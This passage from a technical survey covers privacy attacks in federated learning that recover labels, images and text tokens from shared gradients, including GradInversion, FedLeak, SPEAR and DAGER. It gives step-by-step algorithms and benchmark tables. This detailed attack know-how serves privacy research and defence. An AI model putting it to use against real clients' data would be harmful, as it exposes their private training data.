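A batch of 64 is far smaller than the 1,000 classes, so batches outgrowing the number of classes can't explain the decline. Part of it probably comes from how Liu and colleagues chose images. They started at a random position in the validation set and moved forward by 1 to 100 images at a time. The set has 50 images per class, so if they stored it in class order, about a quarter of the images would share a label with the one before. The minimum rule would then get at most 88% of labels right in batches of two, close to the 87% they measured. When Yin and colleagues excluded repeated labels, the same rule recovered almost 99% of labels at a batch size of 64.

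A model's confident mistakes can also make an attack recover the wrong labels. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, trained a network to recognise ten kinds of sketch with 97.5% accuracy, then attacked updates to its last layer. One client had five sketches with five different labels, including "line" and "triangle". The network mistook the triangle for a line so confidently that "line" had a positive gradient, +0.0049, which was higher than the +0.0038 for "sun", a label the client didn't have. Choosing the five lowest entries therefore picked "sun" instead of "line" and recovered four of the five labels.

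They also tried to recover label counts when the server saw only the combined update of several clients. If each client takes one gradient step at the same learning rate, this update gives the average gradient of all their examples, so the counting problem is the same with a larger B. The attack built a typical gradient for each class from 96 public sketches and looked for the mixture that best matched the update:

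| Clients | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 8 | 12 | 28 | 56 |
| Labels recovered | 87.5% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Guessing equal counts | 80.0% | 73.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

With five or more clients, the attack did worse than guessing. Perifanis and Pavlidis had given clients the sketches that were hardest for the network to classify, and these produced much larger gradients than typical public sketches. To match their size, the attack inflated the counts of some classes and gave others nothing. With ten clients, it counted no clouds, although there were eight. It correctly assigned no examples to the two classes that no client had. This suggests that the attack can do badly when the auxiliary data doesn't resemble the private data, but clients with more ordinary sketches would probably be easier to attack.

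### Several local steps

If a FedAvg client takes T steps with batches of B examples and learning rate η, and the bias for class i changes by $\Delta b_i$ in total, the count over all the batches is

$$N_i = B\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar p_i^{(t)} + \frac{\Delta b_i}{\eta}\right)$$

The number of unknown totals is still K − 1, but the attacker now needs the average predictions of the intermediate models, which the server doesn't have.

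Geng and colleagues ignore the differences between these models, divide the total update by Tη, and treat the result as a single gradient calculated at the starting model. They report that this approximation could still restore labels and images, and show reconstructions of eight CIFAR-10 images after up to 16 passes over the data.

Wainakh and colleagues found that LLG's accuracy fell to between 55% and 90% when clients with untrained models processed ten batches before sending an update, although this was still better than guessing on all four datasets. Its accuracy changed less during training than it had with single-batch gradients. DLG did better than LLG for most of that test, with about 80% of labels correct at a batch size of eight.

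RLU, the attack in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, tries to reconstruct the missing predictions. It works as follows:

1. Run a small labelled dataset through the starting model to estimate how often it confuses each class with the others.
2. Guess the counts, and use them to simulate how the average logits change at each local step.
3. Compare the simulated final predictions with those of the model that the client returned. If the returned model favours a class more strongly than the simulation does, raise that class's count.
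4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, about five times in total.

For a single step, RLU doesn't need the simulation. It solves a least-squares problem much like iLRG's, but also requires that no count be negative. The small dataset has 100 examples per class, but using only five per class lowered accuracy by at most 3.1 percentage points.

The paper compares RLU with earlier attacks on untrained ReLU networks, using batches larger than the number of classes. LLG and Geng and colleagues' method had the same auxiliary data as RLU. The table gives the share of individual labels recovered after one local epoch and after ten:

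| Dataset | Classes | Batch size | LLG | Geng and colleagues | iLRG | RLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 1 epoch | 10 | 32 | 98.4% | 90.6% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN, 10 epochs | 10 | 32 | 93.4% | 64.4% | 99.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 1 epoch | 10 | 64 | 98.1% | 98.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 epochs | 10 | 64 | 87.5% | 86.6% | 71.7% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 epoch | 100 | 256 | 93.2% | 94.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
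| CIFAR-100, 10 epochs | 100 | 256 | 94.8% | 92.9% | 90.2% | 98.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 epoch | 200 | 256 | 93.8% | 66.6% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10 epochs | 200 | 256 | 92.1% | 72.3% | 93.7% | 97.6% |

After one epoch, a batch larger than the number of classes gave almost no protection against RLU or iLRG. Extra epochs usually lowered label-recovery accuracy, but most labels still leaked. The activation function affected LLG more than the number of epochs. On SVHN, replacing ReLU with tanh, which can output negative features, cut LLG's accuracy after one epoch from 98.4% to 6.3%, while iLRG and RLU still recovered every label.

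Label recovery fell further when the model was already trained and clients also ran multiple local steps. On models with 90% training accuracy and ten local epochs, RLU recovered 75.6% of labels on SVHN, 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and 72.6% on CIFAR-100, while iLRG's rates were 16 to 24 percentage points lower. The paper's text attributes these three figures to iLRG, but the stated gap would then put RLU above 100% on CIFAR-10, so they must be RLU's.

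Uneven client data also made the earlier attacks less accurate. On CIFAR-10, again after ten epochs, iLRG's accuracy fell from 82.0% when clients had fairly similar mixes of classes to 44.9% when the mixes were very different. LLG's fell from 94.1% to 76.6%, while RLU's rose slightly, from 93.1% to 96.1%.

Momentum in the client's optimiser can also make an attacker's label counts less accurate. Each step repeats part of the previous ones, so early batches affect the final update more than late ones. Strong momentum cut iLRG's accuracy on SVHN to 11.4%. RLU, which adjusts the weight of each step to account for momentum, still reached 91.6%. The server often knows the momentum setting because it chooses the training rules.

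## GradInversion: batches of ImageNet photographs

An attacker who knows the labels in a batch still has to find the images. Before 2021, gradient matching had recovered ImageNet photographs only one at a time, and its best result on a large batch was a few recognisable 32 × 32 pixel images out of 100. Yin and colleagues attacked the average gradient of 8 to 48 ImageNet photographs, each 224 × 224 pixels, on a ResNet-50. That network has enough parameters to give one equation per unknown for about 169 such images, so the gradient did not obviously provide too few equations to determine the batch, and the harder problem was finding the right images among all the wrong ones.

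### From noise to photographs

The attack, GradInversion, first infers the labels with its minimum rule and then holds them fixed. Starting from random noise, it adjusts the dummy images x′ to minimise

$$\alpha_G\sum_l \lVert g'_l - g_l\rVert + R_{\text{fidelity}}(x') + R_{\text{group}}(x')$$

The first term compares the dummy and shared gradients layer by layer. Yin and colleagues found that Euclidean distance worked better here than the cosine distance Geiping and colleagues used. The other two terms are image priors.

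The fidelity term penalises total variation and very large pixel values. It also uses the means and variances from batch normalisation. A trained network stores running averages of these statistics, one pair for each channel of features, and they describe the features that real photographs typically produce. For each layer l, the attack penalises the dummy batch for departing from a target mean and variance:

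$$\sum_l \lVert \mu_l(x')-\mu_l^{*}\rVert + \sum_l\lVert \sigma_l^2(x')-\sigma_l^{2*}\rVert$$

Speckled noise produces unusual features, so this penalty steers the search away from it.

The group term deals with misplaced objects. A convolution responds to an object in much the same way wherever the object appears, so searches from different random starts tend to find the right object in slightly different positions. GradInversion runs several searches together, eight in the main tests:

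1. Average the eight versions of each image, pixel by pixel.
2. After the first 5,000 steps, and every 100 steps from then on, warp each version to line up with that average, and average the warped versions. This alignment is called registration.
3. Penalise each version for differing from the resulting average.

The search takes 20,000 steps, and the attack adds a little random noise at each one to encourage exploration. Yin and colleagues tested batches of up to 48 images on a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory.

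### What each part contributed

Yin and colleagues added the terms one at a time on a batch of eight:

| Terms in use | Gradient distance | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting noise) | 8.625 | 9.96 | 1.351 |
| Gradient matching | 4.190 | 10.75 | 0.919 |
| Adding the fidelity term | 3.206 | 12.06 | 0.655 |
| Adding a plain average of the eight searches | 2.918 | 12.26 | 0.578 |
| Registering the searches before averaging | 2.685 | 12.93 | 0.484 |

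With gradient matching alone, the images stayed noisy and features from one leaked into another. The fidelity term gave the largest gain in PSNR.

The gradient distance also fell with each added penalty, from 4.190 to 2.685 overall. This is surprising because a perfect optimiser would match the gradient best when it had nothing else to minimise. The search that used only the gradient must therefore have stopped well short of the best match. At this batch size, the priors helped partly by making the search easier, as well as by choosing among images that fitted the gradient equally well.

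Even the best average PSNR, 12.93 decibels, means a typical pixel error of about 23% of the brightness range. Yin and colleagues got this result with a favourable network, a ResNet-50 that had learned its features without labels and had only its last layer trained to classify. PSNR fell to 11.77 on a ResNet-50 trained in the standard way and to 10.73 on a ResNet-18. They concluded that networks with stronger features leak more.

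### Identifying images in a batch of 48

The reconstructions got worse as the batch grew. To measure how much image-specific information remained, Yin and colleagues searched the dataset for the photograph with features closest to each reconstruction's, and counted how often it was the original. With batches of 48, the search found the original for about 28% of 240 images.

The ImageNet validation set used in the test has 50 photographs per class, so an attacker who knew only the label and guessed would be right 2% of the time. The gradient therefore revealed a great deal about some individual images. But the test requires a collection that already contains the private photograph. Identifying a photograph from a blurred reconstruction is easier than making out its contents without the original, although a few images in the batches of 48 were recovered almost completely.

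Images with large gradients leaked more. Yin and colleagues took the image with the longest gradient in each class and built batches from these. The share they could identify at a batch size of 48 nearly doubled. They reported the correlation without explaining it, but the formula for the average suggests a reason. For any image t,

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\Bigl(g_t + \sum_{k\neq t} g_k\Bigr)$$

Suppose the 48 images in a batch have gradients of equal length, at right angles to each other. Each gradient accounts for 1/48, or 2%, of the squared length of their sum. If one gradient is five times as long as the others, its share is 25/72, or 35%. An optimiser can then reduce the mismatch far more by reconstructing that image accurately than by improving any other.

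The images with the largest gradients are mostly those the model predicts badly, because the logit gradient shrinks as predictions improve. Training shrinks the gradients of typical images, which leaves unusual ones more exposed.

This can't fully explain the experiment, because every image in those batches had a large gradient for its class, so no single image needed to dominate. Larger gradients also give the matching term more influence relative to the priors, whose weights were fixed. Images that a model gets badly wrong are also often unusual, which would make them easier to tell apart in a search of the dataset. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

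### The private batch's own statistics

The main objection to GradInversion is that, in its best results, the target means and variances came from the private batch itself. ResNet-50 normalises 26,560 channels, so the attacker received 53,120 numbers about the private images in addition to the gradient. Yin and colleagues justified this by pointing to distributed systems in which workers share these statistics so that all normalise the same way.

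They also tested the attack with the averages stored in the model, which any server has. The table compares the two versions with other methods on batches of eight:

| Method | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Leakage from Gradients | 10.25 | 1.319 |
| Geiping and colleagues | 11.70 | 0.749 |
| DeepInversion, which uses labels but no gradient | 10.13 | 0.728 |
| GradInversion with the model's stored averages | 11.24 | 0.633 |
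| GradInversion with the private batch's statistics | 12.93 | 0.484 |

Without the private statistics, GradInversion had a lower PSNR than the older attack by Geiping and colleagues, although its images were closer to the originals by LPIPS. It was also not far ahead of DeepInversion, which generates realistic images of a given class from a trained network without using the gradient. On a third measure, which compares the spatial frequencies in two images, GradInversion scored 0.232 and DeepInversion 0.238 (lower is better), which suggests that much of the realism came from the prior.

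Huang and colleagues had found the same dependence when they re-tested Geiping and colleagues' attack in 2021. The reconstructed images got worse once the attacker had to estimate the private statistics.

In *SoK*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) ranked the assumptions behind gradient inversion attacks from level 0 (information every server has) to level 5 (a malicious server). They put private normalisation statistics at level 4, because clients usually don't need to upload them and designers can easily replace batch normalisation. A careless protocol could still reveal them. If a client returns its updated running averages after one training step, each new average combines the old one with the private batch's value, and a server that knows the proportions can solve for the private value.

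### Re-tests under working conditions

Du and colleagues tested four versions of gradient matching on a ResNet-18, with batches of 1 to 100 images and resolutions from 32 × 32 to 512 × 512. One version had no prior, and the other three used total variation, normalisation statistics and a pretrained image generator, respectively. The attacks worked well only on batches of fewer than about 30 images with resolutions below 64 × 64.

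They then let clients take several training steps before sharing an update. For four CIFAR-10 images, the LPIPS score of a total-variation attack rose from 0.019 after one step to 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. They treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. GradInversion's best average of 0.484 would fail this strict limit, although LPIPS scores are hard to compare between images of such different sizes.

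The attacks also became less effective as training progressed. Du and colleagues attacked nine networks during 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10 and found a serious risk only in the early rounds. On VGG-11, an older image classifier, the reconstructions' PSNR stayed below 10 decibels after about 15 rounds. They concluded that the attacks are "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible" and pose a limited practical threat.

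In *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, Zhu, Huang and Xie tested nine attacks, not including GradInversion, in a simulated federated system. They used 10 or 100 clients, local batches of 10 or 50, and one to five passes over each client's data. With 100 clients, batches of 10 and one pass, Geiping and colleagues' attack produced some vaguely recognisable CIFAR-10 images. It failed when they raised the batch size to 50, cut the clients to 10 so that each had ten times as much data, or increased the passes to five.

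With 100 clients, each trained on about 400 images, so raising the batch size from 10 to 50 reduced the number of local steps from 40 to 8. Fewer steps should have helped the attacker, so the failure at batch size 50 suggests that averaging more images into each gradient made recovery harder.

A larger local batch under FedAvg makes reconstruction harder by mixing more images into each gradient, but also easier by leaving fewer intermediate models for the attacker to simulate. When local batches are small, the second effect can matter more. Guo and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of the client's training settings and found that, after one pass over the data, PSNR was 12.02 decibels for local batches of one and 14.50 for local batches of 16.

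Zhu, Huang and Xie concluded that existing attacks could not effectively expose private data in realistic federated training, even without defences. The strongest attack they tested required adding layers to the model, which then failed to learn properly. They recovered good images with Geng and colleagues' attack when they gave each client only about 50 images and used a fully connected network with one hidden layer. Such a network reached 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86% for a ResNet-18, so few developers would choose it for images.

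Guo and colleagues compared gradient matching, attacks that use an image generator, and attacks by a malicious server. For gradient matching, they varied the batch size from 1 to 64, along with the resolution, network, stage of training and number of repeated labels. Larger batches consistently made the reconstructions worse. They judged gradient matching the most practical of the three because it needs no extra information or interference with the model, but found its results unsatisfactory. They recommended larger batches and several local steps, and wrote that users who followed their full set of precautions need not worry about current attacks.

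That advice goes further than the evidence, because a failed attack shows only that one way of searching did not work. Guo and colleagues used Geiping and colleagues' 2020 attack as their only example of gradient matching, and Zhu, Huang and Xie also relied on older methods.

### What image priors supply, and what they invent

A prior fills in whatever the gradient leaves uncertain. Total variation removes speckle but cannot supply missing detail, such as a face. Normalisation statistics favour images with realistic amounts of edges, textures and other features. A much stronger prior is an image generator, a network trained on public pictures that turns a short list of numbers into an image. The attacker searches for the list instead of the pixels, so the search is smaller and nearly every candidate looks like a photograph. Du and colleagues found that this approach did best on large images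 and batches.

But a generator can produce a convincing picture without any information from the gradient. Guo and colleagues tested this on GGL, an attack that searches the inputs of a fixed generator. They replaced the real gradient with random noise, and the attack still produced realistic images of the right class, because it had the label. When they used a generator trained on ImageNet to attack CIFAR-100 images, the results did not show the right kind of object.

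Zhu, Huang and Xie noticed that GGL's images improved when they gave each client ten times as much data, and again when they raised the number of passes from one to five. Both changes should make the private images harder to recover. The gradient probably had less influence on the result, and the generator had more. With an untrained generator, the attack recovered nothing useful.

Du and colleagues found errors in the details that could identify an image. Reconstructed clocks had the right outline but did not show the correct time, and signs lost their numbers and text. This happened with both a generator and the simpler priors. A medical scan recovered this way could show a believable lesion that the patient does not have.

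A realistic reconstruction is therefore weak evidence of a leak. Better evidence comes from comparing it with what the same prior produces without the gradient, as in the comparison with DeepInversion, or from testing whether the reconstruction can be used to pick out its original from a collection of images. An attacker usually can't run the second test because they don't have the original or a collection that contains it.

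Some generator attacks avoid part of this problem by also adjusting the generator's parameters, which lets it produce images unlike those it was trained on. Guo and colleagues found that one such attack, CI-Net, could match the private images at the pixel level, but only when the target network used sigmoid activations.

### FedLeak: improving the search

In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier attacks failed because they searched badly, not because many wrong images fit the gradient. When they attacked single images with iDLG, the distance between the noisy reconstructions' gradients and the true ones was about 0.15 to 0.2. They then added noise to the real images, changing each pixel by up to 16/255 of the brightness range, and the distance stayed below 0.1. The reconstructions matched the true gradients less closely than the altered real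 images did, so a better search could still improve them.

This agrees with the falling gradient distances in GradInversion's tests. However, Fan and colleagues examined only single images, so their test does not rule out that two different batches can have the same average gradient even if no individual gradients match.

Their attack, FedLeak, makes two main changes to the search. First, it compares only half of the gradient at each step, using the entries that are largest in the dummy gradient. Matching fewer entries can evidently make the solution easier to find. Du and colleagues had seen a similar benefit on GoogLeNet, an image classifier made of blocks with filters of several sizes. Matching only the gradient of the first block, which has 2.27% of the parameters, improved the LPIPS score to 0.088, from 0.205 with the full gradient.

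The second change makes the steps more cautious. Let D be the quantity that the attack minimises. FedLeak computes its derivative at the current images x′ and again at a nearby trial point, x′ + φ, a small distance away in the direction in which D rises fastest. It then updates the images using a blend of the two:

$$0.3\,\nabla D(x') + 0.7\,\nabla D(x'+\varphi)$$

If the two derivatives point in opposite directions, they partly cancel and the step becomes smaller, so the search is less likely to overshoot where D changes sharply. The attack also penalizes total variation and strong activations inside the network, but uses no generator or private statistics.

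Fan and colleagues tested a ten-layer ResNet that started from weights trained on ImageNet. They attacked it at six points during 10,000 rounds of federated training and measured these average PSNRs, in decibels:

| Data | Attack | B = 16 | B = 32 | B = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Geiping and colleagues | 10.26 | 9.58 | 9.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | GradInversion | 11.26 | 10.59 | 10.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | FedLeak | 23.06 | 21.33 | 19.83 |
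| ImageNet | ROGS, a generator attack | 16.26 | 14.18 | 12.96 |
| ImageNet | FedLeak | 20.07 | 19.07 | 19.01 |
| Skin lesions | FedLeak | 23.35 | 22.47 | 22.16 |
| Lung and colon tissue | FedLeak | 18.40 | 17.73 | 16.06 |

Quadrupling the batch size lowered FedLeak's PSNR by only about one decibel on ImageNet and three on CIFAR-10. The medical images were 224 × 224 pixels, so the limits of about 30 images and 64 × 64 pixels that Du and colleagues found applied to the attacks they tested, not to gradient matching in general. FedLeak's results also contradict their finding that only the early rounds of training carry a serious risk. Skin lesions are an easy case, though, because the images have simple structures. FedLeak did worse on tissue slides, which have more fine detail.

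FedLeak also did better on larger networks. For batches of 32 tissue images, it reached 18.92 decibels on a 34-layer ResNet and 17.73 on the ten-layer one. Guo and colleagues had found that larger networks were harder to attack. Both results make sense if a larger network's gradient holds more information but is harder to search, so that only a stronger attack can use the extra information.

Several local steps still gave some protection. On tissue images in batches of 16, FedLeak's PSNR fell from 18.40 decibels after one step to 13.55 after 12. Three volunteers compared the 12-step reconstructions with the originals and judged that 20.4% clearly showed the same content, compared with 0.35% for ROGS. The attack failed when the server could see only the combined update of three clients, which covered 576 images. Averaging still protected the images in these tests, but it took far more images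 than earlier studies had suggested.

### Low-rank updates to vision transformers

Many clients now fine-tune a large pretrained model with LoRA and share gradients only for the small matrices LoRA adds. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* tests whether this protects images used to train a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. It adds a list of numbers, called a positional embedding, to each patch to mark where the patch belongs. Ordinary LoRA training freezes these embeddings, and the same patches in the wrong order can give almost the same gradient, so reconstructions come out jumbled.

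In the new attack, the server sends out a model with extra trainable positional embeddings in its later layers, and clients return the gradients of these too. The network adds each position's embedding to the patch at that position in every image, so the embedding's gradient is an average over the images in the batch but doesn't mix positions. The attacker can use these gradients to work out where things belong within an image, but not which image they belong to.

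The results on CIFAR-10 fit that explanation. With GIAS, an attack that adjusts both a generator's input and its parameters, the extra embeddings raised the average PSNR from 15.77 to 25.91 decibels for single images and from 12.10 to 20.97 for batches of four. The gains were much smaller at batch sizes of 16 and 32. They were also small when clients took several local steps on 16 images, with PSNR rising from about 11 to between 13.1 and 13.6. Both versions of the attack used the same pretrained generator, so the improvement must have come from the extra gradients rather than from detail the generator invented.

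The paper describes the server as honest but curious. The server would not meet Geiping and colleagues' definition of that term, because it changes the architecture to suit the attack. Clients might still accept the change, since the paper reports that the embeddings also improve the model's performance.

Vision transformers seem harder to attack than convolutional networks, even when clients share the full gradient. On batches of 32 tissue images, FedLeak reached a PSNR of 15.64 decibels on a vision transformer and between 16.85 and 19.41 on the seven convolutional networks that Fan and colleagues tested. With batches of 64, the PSNR on the transformer fell to 13.98.

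## Exact recovery from low-rank gradients: SPEAR and DAGER

Gradient matching only approximates the inputs, however good the search. For a fully connected layer followed by ReLU, an attacker can instead calculate every input in a batch exactly, apart from rounding errors. SPEAR, an attack by Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, was the first to do this for batches of more than one example in the honest-but-curious server setting. It needs neither labels nor an image prior.

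### Using the zeros that ReLU leaves

As before, the layer's weight gradient is $G = SX^{\top}$, with the sensitivities in S and the inputs in X. An attacker can factor it as G = LR, but needs the right B-by-B matrix Q to recover S and X:

$$S = LQ, \qquad X^{\top} = Q^{-1}R$$

SPEAR finds Q one column at a time, using the zeros that ReLU leaves in S wherever a neuron is inactive for an example. In an untrained network, about half the entries of S are zero.

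Column j of Q, written $q_j$, turns L into the sensitivities of example j, $Lq_j$. If example j leaves some B − 1 neurons inactive, the matching rows of L must give zero when multiplied by $q_j$. Those B − 1 equations are enough to fix the direction of $q_j$, which has B entries, and leave only its length unknown. The attacker doesn't know which neurons are inactive for the same example, so SPEAR guesses:

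1. Factor the gradient with singular value decomposition. Its rank gives the batch size.
2. Pick B − 1 rows of L at random and calculate the direction q for which they all give zero.
3. Multiply the whole of L by q. A correct direction gives one example's sensitivities, about half of which are zero. A wrong direction gives a mixture of several examples' sensitivities, which has few zeros apart from the B − 1 that the attacker forced. Discard q if there are too few zeros.
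4. Repeat until there are at least B different directions.
5. Use the bias gradient to find the length of each direction, then calculate the inputs.

The cut-off in step 3 can be strict. With 400 neurons, requiring at least 39.5% of the entries to be zero rejects fewer than 1 in 100,000 correct directions.

Some wrong directions still get through, so SPEAR checks the whole recovered batch with a sparsity score. It runs the recovered inputs through the layer and, for each neuron and example, compares the neuron's input with its recovered sensitivity. They agree if the sensitivity is non-zero when the input is positive and zero otherwise. The score is the share of the mB pairs that agree, where m is the number of neurons, and it normally reaches 1 only for the correct batch. If the score is below 1, SPEAR swaps in other candidate directions that raise it, and keeps sampling if that fails.

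### A batch of two

In this example, a layer of five neurons receives the two three-pixel images from the first section, (0.2, 0.6, 1.0) and (0.8, 0.4, 0.0). One factorisation of the gradient has (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (−0.3, 0.1, 0.5) as the rows of R. The table gives the matching rows of L and the real sensitivities divided by the batch size, which the attacker can't see.

| Neuron | Real sensitivities | Row of L | L times (1, −1) | L times (1, 1) | L times (1, −2) |
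|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0, 0.3 | 0.3, −0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −0.1, 0 | −0.1, −0.1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0, −0.2 | −0.2, 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

With a batch of two, the attacker uses one row for each guess and finds the direction in which that row gives zero. Choosing neuron 1's row gives the direction (1, −1), in which neuron 3's row also gives zero. Choosing neuron 2's row gives (1, 1), which also produces a second zero. Neuron 5 responds to both images, so its direction, (1, −2), produces only the zero that the attacker forced, and SPEAR discards it.

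The two remaining columns are twice the real sensitivities. After rescaling, they must sum to the bias gradient, (0.2, 0.3, −0.1, −0.2, 0.4), so both scale factors are one half. The columns of Q are therefore (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying R by the inverse of Q gives the private images, (0.2, 0.6, 1.0) from adding R's rows and (0.8, 0.4, 0.0) from subtracting them.

In a batch this small, a useful row belongs to a neuron that is active for only one image, and dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient is already enough to recover that image. SPEAR is more useful in larger batches. With 20 images, a given neuron has about a 1 in 52,000 chance of being active for exactly one of them, so a layer of 200 neurons will almost never contain one. But each image leaves about 100 of the 200 neurons inactive, and SPEAR needs only 19 of those.

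### Why the search becomes so long

SPEAR requires the batch size B to be smaller than both the number of neurons and the number of input values. The inputs and the sensitivities must each be linearly independent, so a batch containing the same image twice would break the method. Each example also needs at least B − 1 inactive neurons whose sensitivities to the other examples are linearly independent. If the ReLU comes before the layer instead of after it, the zeros are in the inputs, and the method works with the two factors swapped.

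Under these conditions the gradient almost always determines the batch, but finding it can take a very long time. The chance that B − 1 randomly chosen neurons are all inactive for a particular example is $1/2^{B-1}$. To find every example's direction, the attacker needs on average about

$$2^{B-1}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1B\right)$$

samples. The sum in brackets appears because the attacker keeps finding the same directions again while waiting for the last few. It grows slowly, but the first factor doubles with every additional example:

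| Batch size | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples needed, approximately | 350 | 110,000 | 32 million | 8.7 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ |

Dimitrov and colleagues also allow for samples whose rows are not independent, which raises the estimate for a batch of 16 to about 180,000 samples. Their experiments with layers of 2,000 neurons closely matched the formula. Layers of 200 neurons needed about 20 times as many samples, because samples from a small layer overlap.

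On a six-layer network with 200 neurons per layer, SPEAR recovered 99% of batches of 20 images, at resolutions up to 720 × 720 pixels and in under three minutes per batch. For ImageNet photographs, the average PSNR was about 124 decibels, compared with 19.6 for Geiping and colleagues' attack, which was given the correct labels. With 24 images, SPEAR recovered only 63% of batches, because the researchers stopped at two billion samples and many batches needed more. On the wider network, SPEAR still recovered every batch. About 25 images is therefore a practical limit set by computing time, and the gradient of a larger batch still contains its data.

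An attacker who can guess which neurons are inactive can avoid most of the search. Dimitrov and colleagues first ran Geiping and colleagues' attack, then used its blurry reconstructions to predict the inactive neurons for each image and sampled only from those. They recovered all ten batches of 50 Tiny-ImageNet images they tried, and six of ten batches of 100. In the four failures, more than 97 of the 100 directions were still correct. A rough reconstruction can therefore be a more serious leak than it looks, because it can help an attacker recover the images exactly.

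On a convolutional network, SPEAR recovers the features entering the first fully connected layer, which the attacker must then turn into images. For batches of 16 ImageNet photographs on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the recovered features had a cosine similarity of 0.984 with the real ones. The final images were still far from exact, with an LPIPS score of 0.362 (lower is better), compared with 0.562 for gradient matching alone.

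### SPEAR++: optimising the directions

Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), in *SPEAR++*, replaced the random guesses with dictionary learning, a technique for explaining data as combinations of a few unknown building blocks. Each correct direction q makes many entries of Lq zero. The number of zeros jumps as q changes, so an optimiser can't increase it gradually. SPEAR++ instead minimises the sum of the absolute values of the entries:

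$$\min_{\lVert q\rVert=1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl|(Lq)_i\bigr|$$

This sum tends to be smallest when many entries are exactly zero. Fixing the length of q rules out the useless answer q = 0. The attack runs the optimiser from up to a million random starting directions and collects the sparse results, then applies SPEAR's checks.

The attack's reach depends on the width of the layer. The researchers tested batches of CIFAR-10 images on networks with three hidden layers, and counted a batch as recovered if its average PSNR exceeded 90 decibels:

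| Neurons per layer | Batch size: batches recovered |
|---|---|
| 200 | 20: 95%; 25: 77%; 30: 25% |
| 1,000 | 65: 100%; 100: 41%; 150: 0% |
| 4,000 | 100: 100%; 150: 100%; 210: 7% |

At 200 neurons, SPEAR++ does little better than SPEAR. It improves mainly on wide layers, where more zeros are available to identify each direction. The largest workable batch grows slightly more slowly than the layer width. These limits also depend on the optimiser. A simpler one recovered 77% of the batches of 210 images but did much worse on the narrow network.

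Several local training steps gave limited protection. The inputs to the first layer stay the same at every step, so the total update is still a product of sensitivities and those inputs. The sensitivities keep many zeros as long as few neurons switch on or off during training. With 150 images, a layer of 4,000 neurons and 75 local steps, SPEAR++ recovered 92% of batches, though Bakarsky and colleagues lowered the success threshold to 25 decibels in this test.

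### Testing every word in the vocabulary

Attacks on text don't need ReLU's zeros, because the attacker can list every possible token. Tokens are the words or parts of words into which a transformer splits text, and the transformer represents each one by an embedding of d numbers. Its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, begin by multiplying each token's vector by a matrix of "query" weights. These weights act like a fully connected layer that treats each token as a separate example, so their gradient has rank at most T for a batch with T tokens in total.

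If T is less than d, the gradient normally reveals the span of the batch's embeddings, which is the set of all their linear combinations. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) tests which tokens in the vocabulary have embeddings inside that span.

Suppose each embedding has three numbers and the batch contains two tokens, "cat" at (1, 0, 1) and "sat" at (0, 1, 1). Their span is the plane on which the third number is the sum of the first two. The attacker can work out this plane from the gradient without knowing the tokens. "Dog", at (1, 1, 0), lies 1.15 away from the plane, so the attacker rules it out. Another token could lie on the plane by coincidence, but this is extremely unlikely when embeddings have hundreds of dimensions.

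This gives the tokens in the batch, and in models such as GPT-2 also their positions, because GPT-2 adds position information to the embeddings before the first attention layer. The attacker still has to work out which tokens belong to the same sentence. In a decoder, the type of transformer behind most chatbots, each token is affected only by the tokens before it, so DAGER can build sentences from left to right:

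1. Start with the tokens found in first position.
2. Extend each partial sentence with every token found in the next position.
3. Run each result through the first block of the model, and keep it only if the vector for its last token lies in the span of the second attention layer's gradient.
4. Repeat until no sentence can grow any further.

With eight sentences of ten tokens and eight candidates at each position, this takes roughly 64 checks per position, or 640 in all. In an encoder such as BERT, every token affects every other, so the attacker has to test complete sentences, and eight candidates at each of ten positions give more than a billion combinations.

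### When the tokens fill the space

Petrov and colleagues tested DAGER on sentences from CoLA, SST-2, and Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. Sentences typically have 4 to 9 words in CoLA, 4 to 13 in SST-2, and 10 to 27 in Rotten Tomatoes. They measured the overlap between the recovered words and the real ones with ROUGE-1, which has a maximum of 100. Each embedding has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMa-2.

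| Data and model | B = 16 | B = 32 | B = 64 | B = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, GPT-2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30.3 |
| CoLA, LLaMa-2 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| SST-2, GPT-2 | 100 | 100 | 92.9 | 13.7 |
| SST-2, LLaMa-2 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, GPT-2 | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, LLaMa-2 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

LAMP, an earlier text attack that matches gradients and uses a language model as a prior, scored 6.8 on GPT-2 with only eight film reviews, while DAGER scored 100.

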